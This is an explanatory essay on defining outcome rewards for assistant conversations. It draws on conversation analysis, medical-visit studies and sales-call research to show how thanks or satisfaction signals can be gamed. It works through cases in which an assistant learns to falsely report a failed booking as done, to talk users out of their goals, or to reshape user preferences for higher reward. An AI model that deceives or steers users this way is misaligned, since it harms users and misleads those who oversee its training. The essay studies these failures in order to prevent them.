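# Defining success conditions for assistant dialogue without rewarding users being steered

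## What it means to reward a conversation by its outcome

A dialogue assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language and often carries out tasks for them, such as exchanging an order or booking a ticket. Nearly all current assistants run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further by reinforcement learning. There, the system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. To score conversations, a developer needs a success condition, which is a rule for judging whether a finished conversation went well, or to what degree.

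A rule for rewarding a conversation by its outcome is hard to write because the user reacts to what the assistant says. An assistant can score well by helping the user or by steering them. Steering here means moving a user's goals, beliefs or choices towards what scores well, by means the user did not ask for and would not endorse on seeing them. Developers usually measure success by whether the user reached a goal or was satisfied. Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, offers another starting point because it describes in detail how people show each other that an exchange is complete. Whether that description could serve as a success condition depends first on how training uses success conditions.

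### How a reward changes an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic idea with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many trials, heating a cold room brings more reward, and the thermostat learns a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each state. The designer supplies only the reward and never tells the thermostat to heat a cold room.

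Language models are trained in much the same loop. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

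For a conversation, the state is everything the two parties have said so far and the action is the assistant's next reply. Write u for the user's turns and a for the assistant's. A finished conversation c is then an alternating list:

c = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, aₙ, uₙ₊₁)

The last item may be a "thanks", or nothing at all if the user just leaves. An outcome-based reward R takes the whole list, along with any record of what happened in the world, and returns one number, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same policy, written π, produces different conversations on different occasions, so training aims at an average:

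J(π) = E[R(c)]

J is the expected value of R over the conversations that result when the assistant follows π. Training changes π in small steps to raise J. Developers usually add a penalty for moving π far from the starting model, as Lambert describes. The penalty limits how far π can move to gain reward, but it does not change which conversations R scores highly.

### One reply or the whole conversation

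Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants, needs very little of this. In its standard form, Lambert notes, the developer draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one reply, the reply gets a score, and the episode ends. The reply has no effect on the next prompt. Because no user answers, the model can't raise its score by changing what a user says later, though it can still do so by impressing whoever judges the reply.

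Scoring each reply on its own is short-sighted. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that high scores on every reply need not add up to a good result. If a user wants an engaging article, the assistant may write a fine introduction and then a fine conclusion that do not fit together, when a question about tone would have served the user better. But a question tends to look worse than an answer when each is judged alone. *CollabLLM* therefore scores each reply by the average final score of the conversations that could follow it. It estimates that average by having a language model play the user for a few more turns. The final score combines success at the task, a deduction for length, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the resulting model raised satisfaction by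 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Gains of this size are a good reason to want outcome-based rewards, despite their dangers.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proposes using real conversations instead of a simulated user. A company deploys its assistant, logs a batch of conversations with their outcomes, and fits a model that predicts, for any point in a conversation and any candidate reply, how well things will turn out. The company then trains the assistant on single replies, with this prediction as the reward, and deploys it again. The paper's own tests used simulated negotiations. The underlying reward is zero until an outcome arrives, and the paper's examples of outcomes are a completed task, a resolved issue and a purchase. The company wants the purchase, but the user may or may not be better off for it.

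Adding turns does not by itself make a score harder to game. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a multi-turn training run in which the reward was the mean score of all replies, each scored in light of the conversation before it. The trained policy learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions in one reply.

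### Why the user's turns are part of the problem

With whole conversations a difficulty enters that the thermostat does not have, and one line of notation is enough to show it. The probability of a particular conversation is a product of the choices each party makes:

P(c) = P(u₁) × π(a₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × …

Training adjusts only the factors marked π. But every user factor after the first is conditioned on the assistant's earlier replies, because what people say next depends on what they have just heard. Changing a₁ therefore changes which u₂ is likely, and u₂ is part of the list that R scores. So the policy can raise J either by serving the user better or by changing the user, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

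Suppose a booking has failed, and the reward R is 1 if the user's last turn contains a thank-you and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, 30% of users say thanks when the assistant tells them the truth, and 90% do when it tells them the booking went well. A policy that gives the false answer with probability p then has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.6p. Training that raises the expected reward will push p towards 1, even though nobody asked for lies and the definition of R doesn't include them.

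Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a content recommender whose designers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by predicting people better or by changing its audience into people who are easier to predict, and the designers' measure does not distinguish between the two. Krueger and colleagues add that training on human feedback has the same gap, since one way to get better feedback is to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. They do not conclude that influence is bad in itself. A collision alarm is meant to change how drivers behave, and an assistant that mentions a cheaper flight on Thursday is likewise meant to influence the user. A rule against all influence on users would rule out much of what makes an assistant useful.

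Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the user's preferences as changing. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob would initially rate the first such item at −100, but after his conversion he rates each further item at +100. If the system is rewarded with the rating Bob gives at each step, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 over three steps, a net gain that grows over longer horizons. Leaving Bob alone is best by his original preferences and converting him is best by his later ones. No policy is best by both, so somebody has to choose which preferences count. Anyone who defines a success condition for dialogue also makes that choice, even if they never think about it. If they use a rating given at the end of a conversation, they are relying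 on preferences that the conversation may have changed.

The dependence can also make a good assistant look bad. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, with invented figures, in which two models help people write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but one more often writes an excellent draft, and users who receive one come back with a harder request. On those hard requests, the stronger model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. Over two rounds, the stronger model scores about 81% and the weaker about 87%, because more of the weaker model's users kept to easy requests. A model's overall score can also rise because it moves users towards easier requests, even if it gets no better at handling any of them. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which people did change their prompting after seeing a model's output.

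### A judgement or a check

Developers mostly get R in one of two ways. One is to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) summarises the usual method, in which people see two replies to the same prompt and choose one, and training fits a score r that tends to be higher for the chosen reply. Under the standard formula, the probability that people prefer reply y to reply z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model can cover anything people have opinions about, but it also reproduces their mistakes. If the people who compared replies could not tell a true confirmation from a false one, the model has no basis for scoring the false one lower.

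Alternatively, the developer can replace the reward model with a verification function that gives a reward only when a result is demonstrably correct. This works well for mathematics and program code, where someone can define correctness in advance, but badly for tasks where no one can.

Some conversations have results that can be checked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service assistants with a simulated user who asks for things like a changed flight. The user sees the assistant's messages but not its interactions with the booking system. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in and searches the assistant's messages for any information the user needed. The reward is 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise, whether or not the user thanks the assistant. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary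 but not sufficient for success, since an assistant could make the right change without first getting the confirmation that the company's rules require. The check also relies on a task carefully written to have exactly one correct end state, which real users don't provide.

A single 0 or 1 also gives little indication of which of perhaps dozens of turns made the difference. The natural remedy is to reward each turn, and the training environments of *UserRL* (2025) do so on the grounds that some turns explore while others solve part of the task. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that this can make performance worse. They trained airline assistants on the database check, and their larger model passed 68% of test conversations with the outcome reward alone but 54% when they added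 plausible-looking bonuses for individual steps, such as looking up a reservation. They attribute about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, so the bonuses explain only part of it. Still, the lookups were equally common in passing and failing conversations, so rewarding them gave the model no information about success.

### Four endings of one booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight, and the booking fails. The user cannot see the booking system and knows only what the assistant reports. The failed booking comes from an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), but the rest of the example is illustrative.

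| Ending | The booking | What the assistant does | The user's last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | confirms it | "thanks" |
| B | fails | says that it worked | "thanks" |
| C | fails | talks the user out of the trip | "okay, never mind, thanks" |
| D | fails | says that it failed | none; the user leaves |

Three measures could distinguish these endings. Completion is whether the two parties have shown each other, through their turns, that the exchange is finished. Goal attainment is whether what the user came for has happened. Satisfaction is whether the user is pleased, which in practice is judged by a signal such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a word of thanks.

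A is clearly the best ending. D should come next because the user has no ticket but knows it, and can try another airline that afternoon. In B the user may find out at the airport. In C the user has given up a trip without ever hearing that the booking failed. Whether B or C is worse depends on how much the trip mattered, and a success condition can leave B and C unranked as long as it ranks D above both.

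Crude measures get this sort of ranking wrong in practice. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues, 2027) looks back on years of work with voice assistants in older adults' homes, where the team at first took frequent use as a sign of success. In a 20-week study of medication reminders, about 38% of user interactions stemmed from misunderstandings, with people repeating themselves, rephrasing, or asking why the reminder had come. Counting interactions made these failures look like engagement.

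The order matters because common training methods compare conversations with each other. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method on which Modecrua and colleagues build, the developer runs several conversations from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the booking system is down, so ending A cannot occur, and a group of four conversations produces one B, one C and two Ds. A reward for thanks gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, which normalize to +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the lie and the dissuasion more likely and the honest report less likely. A reward that checks only whether a ticket exists gives all four a 0, so the assistant doesn't learn to prefer honesty to lying. Both rewards put A at the top, as almost any reward would, so what an assistant learns to do when it cannot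 complete the task depends on how the success condition orders B, C and D.

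## How people show each other that an exchange is complete

In three of the four endings of the flight booking, the user says thanks, and in the fourth the user just leaves. Conversation analysts have studied what a closing "thanks" does and how people interpret an ending without one. Their account explains why "thanks" looks like good evidence of success, and why users can say it as readily after a lie as after getting a ticket.

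### Recordings, and whose view counts

The sociologists Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), studied audiotapes of unstaged conversations, many of them telephone calls. Transcripts in this tradition include details that ordinary ones leave out, such as silences in tenths of a second, overlapping speech, stretched sounds and words that break off halfway.

Schegloff and Sacks argue that when a conversation is orderly, it is because the speakers made it orderly for each other. Their main rule is therefore that an analyst may rely only on what the speakers themselves treat as relevant. For example, all the recordings were in American English, but an analyst cannot use that fact alone to explain anything, since many other descriptions of the recordings are equally true. An analyst who thinks nationality matters at some point in a conversation has to show that it matters to the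 speakers there.

In conversation, people mostly can't avoid showing how they understand each other. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, takes the exchange "How are you?" and "Fine". By answering, the second person incidentally shows that they took the first turn to be finished, heard it as a question, understood that it called for a description rather than a yes or no, and thought a routine reply would do. The first speaker can check this understanding, and so can anyone with the recording. Conversation analysis is attractive to a developer looking for a success condition because its evidence is in the transcript.

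However, the words alone reveal little. In one call that Schegloff and Sacks discuss, a man rings a woman to invite her over and learns that she is going out to dinner. He tells her to get her clothes on and collect some of that free food, and says they will make it some other time. She replies "Okay then Jack", and they say goodbye. Her "okay" accepts his move to end the call and does not promise that she will get dressed. An analyst can tell this only from where the "okay" comes in the call.

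### An action and the response it calls for

The basic unit of this account is the adjacency pair, two consecutive turns by different speakers in which the first calls for a particular kind of second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting calls for a greeting, and a request calls for the other person to grant or refuse it. Once a speaker has recognizably produced the first part, they should stop, and the other person should supply a matching second part.

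Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020) stress in *Sequence organization* that the pairing of a first turn with a response is a norm, not a statistical regularity. The first turn makes a response due, so people notice if none arrives. In one of their recordings, from a kitchen in Taiwan, a boy asks his mother to save the last of the milk for him. When she says nothing, he asks her at least not to give it to his sister, and she still says nothing. He then adds a Mandarin phrase that asks outright for a yes or no, and she agrees. His persistence shows that he thought a reply was due. People who cannot give the expected response also show that they recognize the norm when they explain its absence, for example by saying "I don't know".

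People use two turns to greet each other or end a call, though one might seem enough. Schegloff and Sacks explain that the second turn lets its speaker show that they understood what the first speaker was aiming at, and whether they are willing to go along with it. The first speaker can then see whether their turn worked. This checks only understanding and acceptance, so a false answer completes a question as well as a true one, provided that the person who asked takes it as an answer.

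### How a pair grows

A textbook by Schegloff (2007) describes how people build a pair into a longer sequence by adding talk before it, between its two parts, or after it.

Talk before the pair often tests whether the main action is worth attempting. In a recording of students that Kendrick and colleagues describe, one asks another whether he actually has a games console, hears yes, and then suggests that he bring it over. If the answer had been no, both would have avoided a refused request. Talk between the two parts deals with whatever is preventing a response. It may clear up a problem with hearing or understanding, or settle a detail. For example, a card player whose partner has told her to put down a pair of cards asks which pair before she plays.

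After the second part, the person who began the sequence can add a short turn that accepts the response and treats the matter as closed. Schegloff calls this a sequence-closing third because it comes in third position, after the action and its response. "Oh", "okay", "got it" and "thanks" can all serve as sequence closers. In a Turkmen example, a woman asks whether a friend owns a hookah, then responds to the answer with a particle much like the English "oh" and says she understands. The other speaker promptly starts on something else, which shows that he too took the matter to be closed. But the person who began the sequence can also use the third position to dispute the response, ask what it meant, or repeat the request.

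Schegloff (2007) points out in *Post-expansion* that a sequence cannot be "possibly complete" until its second part has come. Leaving the room between the first part and the second counts as storming out partly because the sequence has not reached a recognizable close. After the second part, some sequences are complete, as greetings usually are, while others go on. The sequence is only "possibly" complete at that point, since either party can treat the exchange as finished and the other can still continue it.

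Whether a closer works also depends on where it comes. Before the response arrives, the expectation of it constrains everything people say. Afterwards, nothing in particular is pending, and the talk can go anywhere. Schegloff (2007) concludes in *Sequence-closing sequences* that after a long stretch of such talk, no single "oh" or "okay" will be directly recognizable as closing the original sequence. A program that searches a transcript for closing words would therefore have to work out what each one closes.

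Kendrick and colleagues looked for these patterns in 12 languages from 11 families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found additions before, inside and after the pair in every language, although two of the six more specific types were missing from their recordings of some languages. The forms differ more than the structure does. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, routinely repeat an answer back and have it confirmed before moving on. In English, a follow-up of that kind more often signals a problem with the answer, so a scoring rule written for English could wrongly penalize polite, ordinary exchanges in Tzeltal.

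### Why ending a conversation takes work

Finishing a sequence does not finish the conversation. Whenever one person's turn may be over, another person may speak, so turn-taking alone never brings the talk to a stop. Nor can a speaker just fall silent, because the other person will attribute the silence to them and look for a reason, such as anger. The two have to arrive together at a point where the end of one turn no longer calls for another. Schegloff and Sacks call this the closing problem, meaning that people have to bring about an ending, not that they puzzle over how to do it.

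Part of the solution is a final adjacency pair, such as "bye" and "bye". The first speaker proposes to end now, and the second shows that they have understood and agree. But an abrupt goodbye would cut off anything either of them had yet to bring up. People often hold a matter back until it fits something the other has said, and that moment may never come. Schegloff and Sacks mention engineering students at Columbia University who met their dean to air complaints but aired none because, as one of them explained, "the conversation never got around to that."

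People lead up to the goodbye with what Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing. When a topic has come to an end, one speaker says only "okay" or "well", with falling intonation. That speaker has passed up a chance to talk, and the other person can now raise any topic without seeming to change the subject. If the other person also passes, by answering "okay", the two turns become the start of the closing, and the goodbyes can follow. The shortest proper closing has four turns: "okay", "okay", "bye-bye", "bye".

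If the other person brings something up, the talk continues, sometimes for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20. Speakers can also raise new matters later, though they tend to mark them as out of place. After saying thank you, a caller to a radio station adds "oh by the way" and praises the new programming. One pair in the collection start talking again after their goodbyes because one of them does not feel like hanging up. By contrast, "I gotta go" can interrupt a topic and does not invite anything further.

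When a conversation has a single purpose from the start, it matters who moves to close it. Schegloff and Sacks observe that if the caller produces the pre-closing once the matter has been dealt with, that may itself show that the caller finds the outcome satisfactory. If the person called tries to close and the caller won't go along, the caller may be dissatisfied. An assistant's user is in the caller's position, so by this reasoning a user who moves to close unprompted gives better evidence of satisfaction than one who merely agrees that there is nothing else.

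The account covers only conversations that end a spell of talk, as most telephone calls do. People who share an office or a living room let their talk lapse and resume it later without saying goodbye or causing offence. A chat window that stays open on someone's phone is arguably closer to the shared office than to the telephone call. If so, the silence in ending D, where the user learns that the booking failed and leaves, is poor evidence of anything. The user may be annoyed, or may already be looking at another airline.

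### How people catch misunderstandings

Agreement to end an exchange would mean little if people had no way of catching misunderstandings first. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes the practices they use to do this, called repair. The paper uses "repair" rather than "correction" because there need not be a mistake, as when someone searches for a name.

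Chances for repair come in a fixed order. A speaker can fix a problem while still talking or in the brief gap afterwards. If they do not, the other person can point to it in the next turn with "what?", "who?" or "you mean…?", which usually leaves the original speaker to fix it. If the other person does not point to it, the original speaker has another chance in the following turn. Listeners tend to hold back even when they know the answer. In one recording of a game of tag, a boy counting aloud says "eleven" after "six", and the other children wait until he reaches ten before they query it.

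Every turn offers opportunities for repair, and people often don't use them. Schegloff and colleagues give examples of audible mistakes that nobody repairs. A transcript without repair may therefore contain errors that the speakers noticed and left alone, as well as errors nobody noticed.

Schegloff's 1992 paper is about the speaker's later chance to correct a misunderstanding, which arises when the other person's reply reveals it. For example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and begins again. Such corrections have a typical form, though few contain every part: a "no", an acceptance of any apology or excuse the misunderstanding prompted, a rejection of the wrong reading ("I don't mean…"), and the intended reading ("I mean…").

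Schegloff describes this third position, the turn after the reply, as the last systematically provided opportunity to catch a divergence in understanding. Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, also counts a fourth position, from which a speaker can go back and revise their response, and describes a rare case in which a speaker deals with the trouble even later. Even so, if a misunderstanding remains after the third position, the usual means of finding it have failed.

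A speaker can correct a misunderstanding in third position only if the listener's reply reveals it and the speaker wants to correct it. These conditions may not hold when the speaker is a trained assistant. In ending B, the user has understood the assistant's false report, so there is no misunderstanding to correct.

### Ending A, turn by turn

In an invented version of the successful booking, the user first asks, "Can you book flights?" and the assistant answers, "Yes." This pair comes before the main one and lets the user check that a request is worth making. The user then makes the request, "Get me the 9:40 to Lisbon on Friday," and a response is now due. The assistant delays it to ask, "Window or aisle?" and the user answers, "Aisle." This pair belongs between the request and its response, which are the two parts of the main pair. The assistant then gives the response that was due, "Booked.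 You're in seat 14C."

The assistant has granted the request, so the sequence is possibly complete. The user says "Okay", which is a sequence closer. Since it also ends the only topic, it works as a possible pre-closing from the person who started the conversation. The assistant uses the free turn to mention something new: "Check-in opens on Thursday." The user says "Thanks" and leaves. Neither has said goodbye, which might sound abrupt on the telephone but probably does not in a chat window.

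Now suppose that in ending B, the airline's system rejected the booking but the assistant typed "Booked. You're in seat 14C" anyway. Every annotation above still holds. The assistant responds to the request, the user accepts the response, the assistant has a chance to add something, and the two finish together. The participants' displays are the same in A and B, so an analyst who relies only on them can't tell the endings apart.

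Ending C, the abandoned trip, also closes properly, with "okay, never mind, thanks". Like the woman on her way out to dinner, the user who says "okay" may be accepting the end of the discussion without accepting the case against the trip. Whether such a turn shows agreement, understanding or mere compliance needs separate treatment. In ending D, the honest report of failure is still a response to the request, so the main pair is as complete as in A. However, D lacks the user's acceptance and a shared closing.

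Conversation analysis describes exactly how two parties complete an exchange together. One offers to treat the matter as finished, the other accepts or reopens it, and both can see from the turns whether it is finished. Analysts decline on principle to judge whether the result was true, useful or wanted, because the answer may lie outside anything the participants have shown each other. Schegloff and Sacks write that a caller's pre-closing may show a satisfactory resolution, but they specify that it is satisfactory to the party who makes the pre-closing. A developer who rewarded only displayed completion would score A, B and C equally and D below them, and the reward for thanks has the same fault.

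### Is talking to a machine conversation?

All of this comes from talk between people, and some researchers deny that it applies to talk with machines. Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, argue that it is a mistake to treat voice assistants as participants in a conversation. They draw on recordings from households that had an Amazon Echo, a speaker that responds to its name. At one family dinner, a mother asks aloud how to tell the device that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. Her question contains the device's name, so it reads out the list. She then addresses the device directly and gets the same list again. Meanwhile, the father, who heard her question as a request for help from the people at the table, suggests a command that should work. Reeves and Porcheron argue that people regulate such a machine by managing what it picks up and adjusting their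 wording until it produces what they need.

Korbut (2023) takes the opposite view in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, finding that callers to a Russian city's information line had plenty of trouble with its chatbot but handled it by conversational means. The study examined 100 calls from May 2019. The chatbot matched callers' words against lists of keywords and waited four seconds before each of its turns. One caller asked for a clinic's telephone number, heard nothing, and asked twice more in different words. In Korbut's interpretation, she took the silence to mean that her wording was inadequate, much as she might have with a person.

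Korbut and earlier critics disagree about what conversation requires. The critics had pointed out that when a voice device treats a statement as a question, users regard this as a fault to be fixed. Korbut replies that people make the same mistake with each other and also have to correct it. Korbut's definition requires only that one party can make sense of every turn as part of a conversation, and that the machine follows the basic procedures of having one speaker at a time and changing speakers. Critics who want understanding on both sides will not accept this definition.

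For reward design, the label matters less than the fact, accepted by both sides, that users bring the practices of ordinary talk with them, whatever the machine is doing. Even Reeves and Porcheron describe the methods people use to regulate these devices as conversational. A user's "okay" or "what?" therefore still shows how that user took the last reply. The assistant's turns are weaker evidence because training shapes them to raise a score, so a fluent "got it" from the assistant may reflect only that such phrases scored well.

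It is less certain how far this holds for endings. The Echo and the keyword chatbot are much cruder than current assistants, so we may learn little about today's systems from their particular failures, although Reeves and Porcheron doubt that better technology would remove the need to regulate it. Korbut analysed only how the calls began, and names closings as a subject for further study. It is reasonable to guess that a user's "thanks" closes an exchange with a machine as it does with a person, but neither study tested this.

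## Agreement, understanding and compliance

In ending C, the user types "okay, never mind, thanks" and stops asking for the flight. They may now think the trip was a bad idea, or they may just be tired of arguing. To score this conversation, a developer has to decide what the user meant by "okay", which can mean several things.

### What a short reply can do

Suppose the assistant writes, "The 9:40 is full. The 11:15 lands at two and costs £30 more. Shall I book it?" The user might do any of the following.

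| What the user does | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| acknowledges receipt | "okay", while more messages are arriving | the user has seen the message |
| claims understanding | "okay, got it" | the user says that they understand |
| demonstrates understanding | "so I'd miss my one o'clock meeting" | the user has worked out something the message did not mention |
| accepts the proposal | "okay, book it" | the assistant may go ahead |
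| gives way | "okay, fine", after two objections | the assistant may go ahead, but the objections still stand |

Compliance means going along with a proposal, whether or not one understands it, agrees with it or gains from it. Accepting and giving way are both forms of compliance. A bare "okay" could be anything in the table except a demonstration of understanding, which usually takes more words.

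A user may use the same final words to accept something or to give way, so one has to look at what came before to tell which happened. Schegloff and Sacks likewise found that the words people use to close a conversation do not by themselves show what the speaker is doing.

### Claiming to understand and showing it

The distinction between claimed and demonstrated understanding comes from lectures by Harvey Sacks. Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, retells an example that Sacks made up. One person asks where another is staying and hears "Pacific Palisades", a district of Los Angeles. If the first person replies "oh, Pacific Palisades", they have only claimed to know the place, because anyone can repeat a name. If they reply "oh, at the west side of town", they have shown that they know it. If they reply "oh, in the center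 of town", they are wrong, but the other person can hear the mistake and correct it, which they couldn't do if the first person had only repeated the name.

Success should not depend on users demonstrating understanding by restating what they have been told. As Mondada notes, people rarely set out to demonstrate understanding, and conversation works without what Moerman and Sacks called "surprise quizzes". An assistant that made users restate every booking would be tiresome, and users would soon learn to paste its words back.

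A listener's "uh huh" is weak evidence of understanding. Mondada cites Schegloff's argument that a listener who says only "uh huh" has passed up a chance to ask what the speaker meant, and so treats the talk so far as clear enough to continue. But people also let problems go by out of politeness or haste. An explicit "I understand" is not necessarily better evidence, because people say it to introduce a complaint or to get a task over with. They also say "I don't understand" to resist what someone is asking of them.

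Doing a task correctly does not prove understanding either. In classroom studies that Mondada discusses, teachers recognize that a student can do an exercise without having understood it. Similarly, a user can pick a fare, enter the right card number and complete a booking without knowing that the fare is non-refundable.

### How people show reluctance

People seldom refuse outright, and they avoid doing so in regular ways. The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz, in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984), examined how people respond to opinions. They usually agree at once and without qualification, but tend to disagree only after a pause or a "well", often agreeing in part before giving a reason for differing. Invitations and requests work similarly. People can accept with just "Sure", but they tend to refuse with something like "Well, I'd love to, but my parents are visiting."

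Analysts call this pattern preference organization. "Preference" here refers to the form of the turns, not to what anyone privately wants, so a person who dreads a party may still accept promptly. The preferred response also depends on what came before. When someone criticizes themselves, for instance, people delay and soften agreement rather than disagreement.

Because refusals start late, a pause can be the first sign of one. In *Parent Resistance to Physicians' Treatment Recommendations*, Stivers studied doctor's visits for children with coughs and colds. Doctors and parents behaved as though the parent had to accept the recommended treatment before the visit could move on, so parents could bargain just by withholding acceptance.

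Stivers and Tate's *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* (2022), a review of research on medical visits, shows that doctors interpret the same response differently after a diagnosis than after a treatment recommendation. Patients don't have to respond to a diagnosis, so doctors accept silence, "mm hm" or "got it" without comment. After a treatment recommendation, doctors hear silence or "mm hm" as resistance, and they explain why the treatment is a good one, ask "Does that sound okay?" or change the plan. Patients who resist more actively usually ask a question, such as "So there's no medicine?", and seldom refuse. Stivers and Tate put the rate of active resistance at 10% to 22% in primary care and as high as 40% in child neurology. A program looking for reluctance would therefore have to know whether the last turn gave the user information or proposed something.

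Resistance does not show that the proposal was bad. Stivers and Tate report that when parents resist a treatment without antibiotics, doctors in the United States and China become more likely to prescribe antibiotics that the child does not need. A doctor who gives way in these cases leaves the child worse off.

### How a question shapes its answer

Customer-service agents often finish by asking, "Is there anything else I can help you with?" A trial in American doctors' offices gives developers a reason to be careful about taking a "no" as confirmation that everything is settled.

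*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) studied 20 family physicians, half in Los Angeles County and half in a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute complaints. Before the visit, patients listed everything they wanted to discuss. Each physician saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the physician to ask later patients either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". Physicians were to ask it just after the patient had explained the main problem. Using video recordings, the researchers counted a listed concern as unmet if it did not come up in the visit.

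Compared with usual visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns. The "anything" question had no statistically significant effect. Neither question made visits longer. The researchers suggested that "any" encourages a no because it mostly belongs in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any questions", while "some" encourages a yes.

Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else" and 53% when asked about "anything else". Suppose a developer gave an assistant a reward of 1 whenever the user said they had nothing to add. With patients like these, who all had more to add, "something else" would earn an average of 0.10 and "anything else" 0.47, so training would favour "anything else", the wording that left more concerns unspoken.

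A later British trial did not find the same effect. *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations* (Stuart, Leydon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 320 consultations recorded by 21 general practitioners in southern England. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to ask about "any" other concerns, to ask about "some" other concerns, or to carry on as usual. The three groups did not differ significantly in the concerns patients raised, satisfaction or the length of the visit. The doctors had mostly asked the question as instructed, so poor delivery is an unlikely explanation. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between "some" and "any".

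The evidence on when to ask is more encouraging. Stuart and colleagues coded 185 of the British videos, about half of which showed doctors who had learned to ask early. Patients of these doctors volunteered 61 of the 72 further concerns raised during the opening of the visit. Patients of the other doctors raised 65 of the 90 that came up while the doctor was recommending treatment. Stuart and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients took "anything else?" late in an appointment as a move to end it. A user who says no to that question near the end of a conversation may likewise only be agreeing to stop.

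### Getting a yes without asking for one

Salespeople have more to gain from agreement than doctors do. *Putting persuasion (back) in its interactional context* (Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2020) analysed 150 unsolicited calls in which people selling office equipment tried to arrange meetings with British schools and companies. Normally the two parties agree to meet and then look for a date. Some of the salespeople started looking for a date first, which implied that the other person had already agreed.

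In one sales call, the salesperson mentions wanting to fix a time for an expert to drop by, then immediately asks whether the prospective customer has a date in mind. The customer says "okay" just as the salesperson starts the question. Humă and colleagues do not regard this "okay" as an acceptance, and the scheduling is already under way when the customer says it. The customer then looks for a free day and suggests Tuesday. Nobody had asked whether the customer wanted a meeting, but a reader of the transcript could easily conclude that the customer had agreed to one and helped to arrange it.

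In another call, the salesperson asks to "reschedule" a meeting from the previous year for March. The customer can easily object to the date, but to refuse the meeting itself, they would have to dispute that they ever agreed to one. Humă and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the earlier meeting existed and do not need to know, since they are studying how the request works. But whether it existed matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to reward the call.

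Humă and colleagues note that customers refused more readily when salespeople asked for a meeting directly. They conclude that persuasion in these calls is less about changing customers' attitudes than about making it awkward to refuse. Their earlier paper, *Persuasive conduct* (2018), describes related techniques, such as getting the customer to accept a series of reasons before revealing that they lead to a meeting. Customers can still resist these techniques, and Humă told Loughborough University, for *tricks cold callers use to keep you hanging on*, that only a very small percentage of cold calls end with an appointment. In *Resistance in business-to-business "cold" sales calls*, customers blocked the salesperson by moving to end the call, or stalled by putting off a decision about a date.

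An assistant in a chat window cannot talk over its user, because the user gets a turn after each message. But it can put a proposal and a follow-up question in the same message: "October will be cheaper. Would the 6th or the 13th suit you?" The user can pick a date without having agreed to October.

### When a yes carries no consent

Some people say yes with no sign of reluctance and still do not mean it. The sociologist Kenneth Liberman, who studied talk between Aboriginal people and white Australians in Central Australia, called this gratuitous concurrence. A person agrees to whatever the other proposes, to keep the encounter smooth or end it, and may not have understood the question. This is serious in a police interview, where a series of yeses can look like a confession. One way to test for it is to also ask the opposite question, since saying yes to both does not show what the person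 thinks. An assistant could do this occasionally.

A reward based on visible resistance would protect people unequally, because an assistant that learned to back off only when users objected would keep pressing those who objected least. Stivers and Tate mention a study in which African American parents never resisted a recommendation against antibiotics, while some parents in every other group did. They stress that researchers know little about such differences, and one study cannot explain this one. The parents may have agreed with the recommendation, or they may have expected that objecting would do no good.

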